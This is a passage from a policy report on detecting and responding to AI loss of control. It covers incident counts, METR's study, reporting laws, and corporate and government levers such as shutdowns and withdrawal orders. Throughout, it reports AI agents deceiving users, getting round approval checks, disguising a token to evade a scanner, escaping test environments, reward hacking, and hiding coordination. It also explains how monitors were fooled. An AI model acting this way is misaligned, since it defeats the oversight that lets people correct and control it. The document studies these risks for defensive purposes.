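The Hugging Face case involved only one company, and judging whether people would usually notice an early loss of control requires data on many systems. The Loss of Control Observatory and METR have collected some of this data. The Observatory counts incidents that users describe online, and METR has studied AI agents inside four companies.

### Counting incidents from public posts

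The observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). In some, AI systems reportedly imitated a user's writing style to give themselves consent, or got round a requirement for human approval. Most of the incidents did no significant harm.

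*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the prototype worked. Software searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included a screenshot or a link to the conversation. A cheap language model filtered out irrelevant posts. A stronger model then scored the rest from 0 to 9 on how credibly they showed an AI scheming or doing something related, such as ignoring a direct instruction. A post needed a score of at least 5 to count, and duplicates counted once.

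Between October 2025 and March 2026, this process reduced 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents. Nearly three-quarters of them had the lowest qualifying score, so raising the threshold by one point would have cut the total to 182. Only one incident scored 8: a volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people were also using many more AI agents by March, and the observatory doesn't know how many. The count depends on at least four things:

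> reported incidents = uses of AI × chance of misbehaviour × chance that someone notices × chance that they post about it

If people used AI twice as much and became 50% more likely to post about a problem, the number of such posts would triple even if AI behaved as before. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, which may have made people more willing to post.

July may not have been the record that newspapers reported, since the prototype had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. The year's total of more than 1,600 by late August averages 200 or more a month, so June seems to have been a quiet month and part of the doubling may be a return to normal.

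The third factor, concealment, is the bigger problem for anyone hoping to use the count as an alarm. Nobody posts about copies that an agent has hidden well, so better concealment would lower the count.

Other public records have different gaps. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, but *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that some came from working through older reports. In the news-based monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. None of these sources can show whether AI systems are misbehaving more often per use.

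AI companies can see far more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Yet outsiders sometimes discover such behaviour first. That month, Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had traded answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. Volunteers then kept finding more such meeting places, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

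### METR's study inside four companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

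When their work was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills they would most need for a hidden deployment.

On hard tasks, AI agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, mostly to finish the task or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

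To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, which current models mostly can't do. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

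METR's study is much more reassuring about the time it takes to act than about the time it takes to notice a problem. A company investigates actively only after somebody suspects something, and at OpenAI most of the delay came before anyone treated the problem as urgent. The study also covered February and March, and by the time METR published it on 19 May, agents at OpenAI had been leaving one another messages for a week.

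METR also keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 combine overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But the agent never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR says routine monitoring could have caught all of these cases if companies had applied it.

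That condition matters, since OpenAI's monitors for AI reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The finding is also partly circular, because an incident gets onto the list only if someone catches it. METR accepts that there could be much worse cases that companies missed or didn't report. 21 of the 44 entries come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and a company that disclosed less would look better on this list.

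### How the signals can fade

The best reason to expect people to notice trouble early is that today's models tend to write down their plans and actions. METR found that the most advanced models need written reasoning to solve hard problems, so software that monitors this reasoning is likely to detect trouble. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly, and many of the observatory's cases were discovered because an agent admitted what it had done.

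Developers could accidentally damage this signal. Suppose a company penalises a model for taking shortcuts during training, and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model might learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking most of them. In a hypothetical case, it might take 100 shortcuts and mention 90 before the training, then take 80 and mention 30 afterwards. Anyone relying on the reasoning alone would think shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds, when they had fallen by only a fifth and the unmentioned ones had risen from 10 to 50.

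A company could catch this mistake by comparing the model's reasoning with its actions, but one in a hurry might take the apparent fall as good news. Training alone could make the reasoning less informative, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

Tests before release are also less reliable if the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reported that in about 29% of the transcripts from one suite, its Mythos Preview model considered that it might be in a test but did not say so in its answers. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better as a result, but it makes good behaviour in those transcripts weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

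Shaffer Shane and colleagues found cases of the opposite mistake, in which a model in ordinary use wrongly decided that it was being tested. A model that can't reliably tell tests from real use will have trouble saving its bad behaviour for real use. That gives some protection for now, but better models will probably make fewer such mistakes.

Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic. It has also deliberately trained a model to sabotage the company and checked whether its audits would catch the model. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the audits can catch such a model if its sabotage is overt. A model that carried out its sabotage patiently would be a harder test of the audits.

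Developers may eventually depend less on what models write. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more broadly that detection has not kept up with what AI can do.

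This evidence makes me fairly optimistic about a company that watches all its agents, including those in tests, and reads their reasoning. Most known failures so far were visible to anyone who looked. My optimism doesn't extend far into the future, because it depends on models continuing to reason in readable text and remaining poor at stealth.

### Who has to report what

Even if a company notices a problem, governments and possible victims may not hear about it for weeks. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two such delays. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only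 when a newspaper asked for comment.

The legal duties at the end of 2026 look like this:

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | The state, in confidence | 72 hours |
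| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | The state | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| US federal law | Nobody, clearly | – | – | – |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In New York, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does the theft of model weights, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. An agent quietly installing copies of itself on rented computers might not meet it either. These laws define incidents mainly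 by how severe the harm is, but an early warning would have to depend on which phase the loss of control has reached.

New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. This may make companies more candid with officials, but other companies and the public will not learn from the reports unless the state shares some of the information.

The EU's wording is broader but unclear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet the attack may not have been a "serious incident", since it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious damage to property. Guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

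OpenAI has also filed a report about the German wiki, which the agents had used in the spring. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The unit that uses these powers had 36 people at the time, according to The Next Web.

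Employees may provide information sooner than official reports. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) mentions new confidential channels for staff and users to report suspected violations. Such a channel could have helped in May, when a team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board but the company's leaders did not. It would have helped only if the team had realised the matter was worth reporting.

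These laws all focus on the developers of the largest models. New York's, for example, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent reporting for open models and the agents people build from them. They cite researchers in Toronto who showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, there might be no developer monitoring it and no company required to report it.

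### Dependence produces no incidents

All of this monitoring looks for events, such as an agent breaking a rule. When somebody sees one, there is a date and perhaps a log, so people can argue about how serious it was. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026), for example, places three incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2 on IST's scale.

Slow dependence produces no such event. If a tax office gradually hands its work to obedient software, no agent has misbehaved and nobody has anything to post, investigate or report. The observatory could go ten years without recording an incident while the whole entrenchment phase took place.

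Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions in which AI plays a large part. They would also measure the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. These indicators could show the direction of change, but nobody knows what level would be dangerous. No country has lost control in this way, so researchers can't check the indicators against a real case.

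They also measure how much people use AI, not how much they depend on it. Suppose two tax offices both use AI for 80% of their assessments. One rotates its staff through manual work and could switch back within a week. The other has dismissed everyone who knew how to do assessments manually. Both offices would get the same score, but only the first could turn off its AI system and still do its assessments.

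Tests of what people can do without AI measure lost skill more directly. The study of clinicians who became worse at finding tumours unaided detected the decline within three months, far sooner than national statistics would. But it covers only one skill in one profession, and an organisation has to interrupt normal work to run such a test. Managers have little reason to do that while everything seems fine.

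Outages could provide some of the same evidence. When an AI service fails for a few hours, a regulator could record how long the hospitals, banks and ministries that rely on it take to resume essential work, and whether that time is growing from year to year. Short outages would still reveal little about a permanent shutdown. They would become rarer as AI services became more reliable, which would also give people more reason to stop practising how to work without AI.

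## Levers held by AI developers and computing providers

An AI company that notices trouble can usually act first, because it controls the computers the AI runs on and can end a run without waiting for a court or regulator. But it may not want to, and ending a run does little once copies of the AI exist elsewhere.

### Technical levers

The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

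| Lever | Who can pull it | How quickly | Main cost | Stops working when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a run | On-call engineers or monitoring software | Seconds to hours | Lost work | Copies run on computers the company doesn't control |
| Revoke credentials and permissions | System administrators | Minutes to days | Interrupted work for anyone sharing the accounts | The AI has other accounts or can create them |
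| Cut network access | Network administrators | Minutes, or weeks if the network needs rebuilding | Slower research | The weights are already outside, or the AI finds a way through |
| Return to an older model | Research or product managers | Hours to days | Lost training or lost capability | The older model has the same fault |
| Retrain | Research staff | Weeks to months | Computing power and delay | The AI hides the fault from tests |
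| Lock or delete weights | Security staff | Hours for one copy, days to find them all | Loss of the model, and of evidence if deleted | A copy survives elsewhere |

Software can end a run much faster than people can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program the company built after Claude models gained access to real systems during tests. The program recognises escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company pays this even when nothing goes wrong, so it may be tempted to cut back on monitoring when a rival is close.

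Revoking a credential is more reliable than trying to stop an AI from using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them as its program ran. This would not have worked if OpenAI had revoked the token.

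Companies can return to an older version of a model without losing much training if they notice a fault early. In February 2026, Anthropic saw that Mythos Preview, during training, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the tasks that had taught these habits, and resumed training. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, it hadn't detected a similar tendency to cheat until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding far more work.

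Developers can try to correct the model itself by retraining it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model that had disguised the token, trained it to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. The replays covered failures OpenAI already knew about, so they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new ones.

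An experiment at Anthropic suggests that retraining can address one cause of misbehaviour. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Removing such tasks from training should therefore help, but Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about them as false alarms.

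A company can also lock a model by encrypting its weights and withdrawing access, as OpenAI (2026) did with its research model after the Hugging Face attack. Deleting the weights protects better against theft, but it destroys evidence and prevents the model from being used again. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases, or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. That promise is a reason to lock models rather than delete them, which means keeping the locked weights secure for decades.

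### Keeping the levers usable

These levers work best if people limit an AI system's access before trouble starts. Stix and colleagues propose doing this by reviewing the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. They start there because a company can decide what an AI may access even though experts don't agree on which abilities would let an AI cause a loss of control, or at what level.

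The review has three parts:

1. Deployment context: would a failure here do severe harm, and could it spread to connected systems before people had time to respond?
2. Affordances: does the task need this tool or connection, and what else could the AI do with it?
3. Permissions: what is the least the AI must be allowed to do, and how much oversight would people lose by allowing more?

An AI might have permission to read posts on a social media site but not to publish any. The coding agent that wiped a database in 2025 had been told not to change anything, but it still had permission to do so. A company that wants an agent only to read a database should give it a read-only account. If that account belongs to the agent alone, an engineer can revoke it without interrupting anyone else.

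OpenAI's agents turned a service meant for installing software packages into a message board. A careful review might have predicted this misuse, but reviewers cannot think of every use that thousands of persistent agents will find for the services they can use. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

They also expect the framework to become less effective as competition pushes companies to relax their restrictions. A more advanced AI might also persuade people to grant it more access, or get around the restrictions. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra similarly calls improving test environments alone a "losing battle" if agents are still inclined to cheat and keep getting more capable.

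Preparing late also diverts staff and delays other work. From April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. But Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside organisations, and the incidents it reported in July happened in one of those tests.

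### Corporate levers

#### Pausing training or a release

Executives can pause a training run within hours, but they rarely pause everything. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Both companies continued other work.

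A pause is useful only if the company does something with the time. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and put those back only after repairing them. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler called the summer pauses a good first step but said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

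#### Published commitments

AI companies have published safety frameworks in which they promise to take certain actions if a model becomes dangerous enough. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to pause together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained such a promise for models with "Critical" abilities. On 7 August, the company determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused some of the work and announced that it would revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra some weeks later.

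The revision does not necessarily weaken the framework, since OpenAI says it wants broader safeguards that apply throughout training. But the company wrote the promise, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and can change the wording afterwards. The promise may still have helped by giving staff and journalists a public standard to hold the company to.

#### Boards and staff

A board can dismiss a chief executive, and since 2024 a committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay a release. A board's authority depends on employees accepting its decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a board decision in its account of the 2026 pauses.

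Staff can also refuse to do certain work, resign or tell outsiders what they know. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to a race towards systems that people might be unable to control.

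An employee who resigns gives up a job but has little effect on the company. A mass refusal can stop a project, but only while the project needs those people. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If AI takes over most of the remaining research, a strike by human researchers might hardly slow the work. Whistleblowing should stay effective for longer, because it requires only that someone inside the company still understands what is happening.

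#### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account and shut down the machines the customer rents. The technical steps take minutes. The provider loses revenue and may face a lawsuit if the suspension was a mistake. It also has to know what the customer is doing, which is difficult when it has promised privacy in the contract.

A case from 2025 shows how long a provider can take to disable a customer's services. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and disabled some of the unit's services on 25 September, 50 days later. By then, according to the newspaper, the unit had moved the data.

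Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. A provider might not be able to tell such an agent from any other customer who pays on time. Requiring a verified person or company behind every large account would help, though an agent could still pay someone to act for it.

### When copying defeats these levers

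All the technical levers work only on machines the company controls, so none of them can stop copies of the weights from running elsewhere. A response can also come too late if others have already copied the AI's work. The OpenAI model that disguised the token also spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment, then posted a new training technique on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the contest had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The technique was harmless, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to recall instructions for an attack.

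Companies that publish their models' weights deliberately give up most of these levers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban users. AISI adds that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI just repeated the requests a few times.

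The developer's last chance to change or withhold a model therefore comes just before it publishes the weights. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to write working attacks on software (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot announced the model on 24 October and published the weights on 4 November, so it had 11 days in which it could still have changed the model or cancelled publication.

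#### How long withdrawal keeps a capability scarce

Even if no copies of a closed model exist, another developer may soon publish an equally capable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

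If *L* is the lag and *t* is how long the closed model has been on sale when its developer withdraws it, then:

> extra time for which the capability stays scarce = *L* − *t*

| Time on sale before withdrawal | Three-month lag (overall) | Six- to seven-month lag (cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6–7 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 5–6 months |
| 4 months | None | 2–3 months |

The true figures could be lower or higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model 64 days after that model's release. Raschka's figure of 93 days also counts the 29 days after that match, because no better open-weight model had appeared by December. If the developer had withdrawn the closed model on its first day, the capability would have stayed scarce for 64 days.

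However, *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, compared with four to six months on public tests. Public tests may therefore make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Withdrawing a closed model might also lengthen the lag, because rivals sometimes train their models on the answers of closed ones.

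AISI calls the lag in cybersecurity a preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Defenders also have to deliver the fixes quickly. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

The lag matters less if the problem is a particular model's goals. If a company withdraws a model for seeking power, this could remove the danger even when an equally capable open-weight model is available, because that model may not share the fault. But the withdrawal would not stop criminals from switching to the open-weight model.

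### Why a company might not pull its own levers

The companies that can intervene fastest also lose the most money by doing so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to the others.

A simple model shows how the incentives could change. Suppose that a pause costs a company *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*, and that the company itself would lose *D* in the disaster. On financial grounds alone, it should pause if:

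> *p* × *D* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs the company $1 billion (*c*) and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point (*p*), and that the disaster would cost the company $50 billion (*D*). The pause is then worth only $0.5 billion to the company, so the company does not pause. If the disaster would cost society $1 trillion, the same pause is worth $10 billion to society as a whole. Liability law could close this gap by making the company pay for more of the damage. If *D* rose above $100 billion, pausing would be in the company's own interest.

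Coordination instead lowers *c*, the cost of pausing. If rivals paused too, the company would keep its customers, and *c* might fall to $0.2 billion. The company would then pause even without any change in liability.

One argument is that reputation, liability and shared danger push companies towards caution. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars, so each has a great deal to lose if people can trace a disaster to it. Executives and their families would also suffer in a global catastrophe, whatever the courts decided.

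The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is evidence that people inside the companies take the shared danger seriously. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. According to Nolan (2026), these included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

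The letter supports the original worry and the reply about equally. The signatories say that competitive pressure discourages any company from slowing down alone, which is why they want outside help. They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree among themselves. Signing also required little of them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, which could help verify a slowdown.

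The companies' actions are better evidence. The summer pauses caused real delays, but they followed embarrassing incidents. Anthropic's three-day rollback in February and its freeze in April came before any of these incidents became public. Companies will evidently use some levers without outside pressure, at least when they sacrifice little by doing so and the fault would also make the product worse. Nobody has yet seen a leading company give up its competitive position for the sake of safety.

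Better incentives also wouldn't help a company that underestimates *p*. OpenAI's on-call staff may have had no financial motive when they let the hacking test continue in June. Rules that require a pause while people investigate, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, are useful partly because they don't depend on anyone estimating the danger correctly.

### Which levers survive into each phase

| Lever | Deployment | Entrenchment | Resource consolidation |
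|---|---|---|---|
| End runs, revoke credentials, cut networks | Work well | Work on known copies, but can disrupt services people depend on | Work only on machines the company still controls |
| Return to an older model or retrain | Work if tests reveal the fault | Can replace a system people depend on, but don't affect hidden copies | Work only on systems that still accept changes |
| Lock or delete weights | Works if no copy has left | Stops new copies from being made at the company | Has little effect |
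| Pause training or a release | Works | Delays a more capable successor but leaves existing systems running | Helps if the AI still needs the company's computers |
| Board decisions and staff refusal | Work if staff cooperate | Weaken as AI does more of the work | Help only where people still run essential equipment |
| Suspend a cloud customer | Works | Can remove hidden copies from rented machines | Works until the AI has other hardware |

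By definition, none of these levers would change the outcome in the disempowerment phase. Government orders to withdraw a model, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, rely on the same technical steps and fail for the same reasons once copies are outside the developer's control.

Suspending a cloud customer's account is the lever most likely to still work after the developer loses control of an AI, because an escaped copy needs somewhere to run. But cloud providers know less than the developer about how the AI behaves. The developer could reduce this problem by agreeing with the main providers in advance on how to recognise its models, whom to contact at any hour and what evidence would justify a suspension. Otherwise, they would have to work this out while the copies spread.

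## Levers held by governments, markets and operators of physical infrastructure

If an AI company is unwilling to stop its own system, or has lost control of some of the copies, governments can order it to act. Lenders, insurers and customers can make it expensive for the company to carry on, and operators of power supplies and networks can cut the AI off. Few of these levers are known to have been used against AI. The clearest case is an order the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026.

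### The June 2026 withdrawal order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

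The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all the models it tested could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers also considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

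Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if it thinks that the company has broken these promises or that circumstances have changed.

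#### Using an export law to withdraw a model

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the law gives the department this much authority. One rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions covered foreign nationals of every country.

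US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if someone "releases" it. A customer who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could argue that access amounts to release because rivals can train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

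The order took a product off the market very quickly. The government acted within three days of the release, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was complying. But an export rule controls who may use a model, not whether the model runs. Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept using both models, so the order would not have stopped Fable 5 if it had been misbehaving inside the company. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend software.

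The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they are weakest for models that nobody can recall. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

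### What governments can order

Of the other legal measures adopted or proposed, only the EU's includes a power, already in force, to withdraw a model.

| Measure | Status at the end of 2026 | Could officials use it to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Law, but doubtful for access to AI models | Yes, as in June, though only for foreign users |
| US access to models before release | Voluntary framework | Not formally |
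| California, SB 53 | Law | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, after an incident |
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, on the EU market |
| Amodei's waiting period | Proposal | It would delay one use of the model |

An executive order of 2 June set up the voluntary framework, under which companies give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order states it does not create mandatory licensing, which would have needed a statutory basis. In practice, companies have had little choice. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026)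 reports that outsiders still did not know in October which models it covers.

Even a well-run framework of this kind would check models late, because the 30 days end at public release and a developer may have used the model internally for months by then. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release check might never have covered it.

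California's SB 53 requires incident reports but does not let the state shut a model down. It also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The definitions may need updating because a threshold based on computing power can go out of date as algorithms improve.

The EU has the broadest power in force. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. The power applies only to the EU market, so a company could obey and keep running the model elsewhere, such as in Texas.

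#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, but in July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on emergency shutdown. It was in committee in August, according to PolicyRisk's page on the bill. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power.

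These companies would have to keep a way to shut down their models and report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, and DHS would verify its compliance.

The bill's triggers are better suited to early warning than those in state laws, because several do not require anyone to have been hurt. They include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its weights. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that DHS had no power to intervene even while the agents were on another company's servers. The bill may also exclude a model that its developer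 has never offered to customers.

A company that ignored an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and carry on. The government's stronger threat would be to ask a court for an injunction.

### A waiting period before the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would make frontier companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training.

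Most levers work only if somebody notices a problem in time. A waiting period applies before anyone suspects a problem, so it gives slow organisations more time. OpenAI took 69 days from its agents' first message to contain them. A delay of that length would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

A 90-day wait would also have helped in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 completes its successor in November. If the wait had begun at the start of September, Agent-4 could not have worked on the successor until the end of November, and the oversight committee could have investigated before the successor existed.

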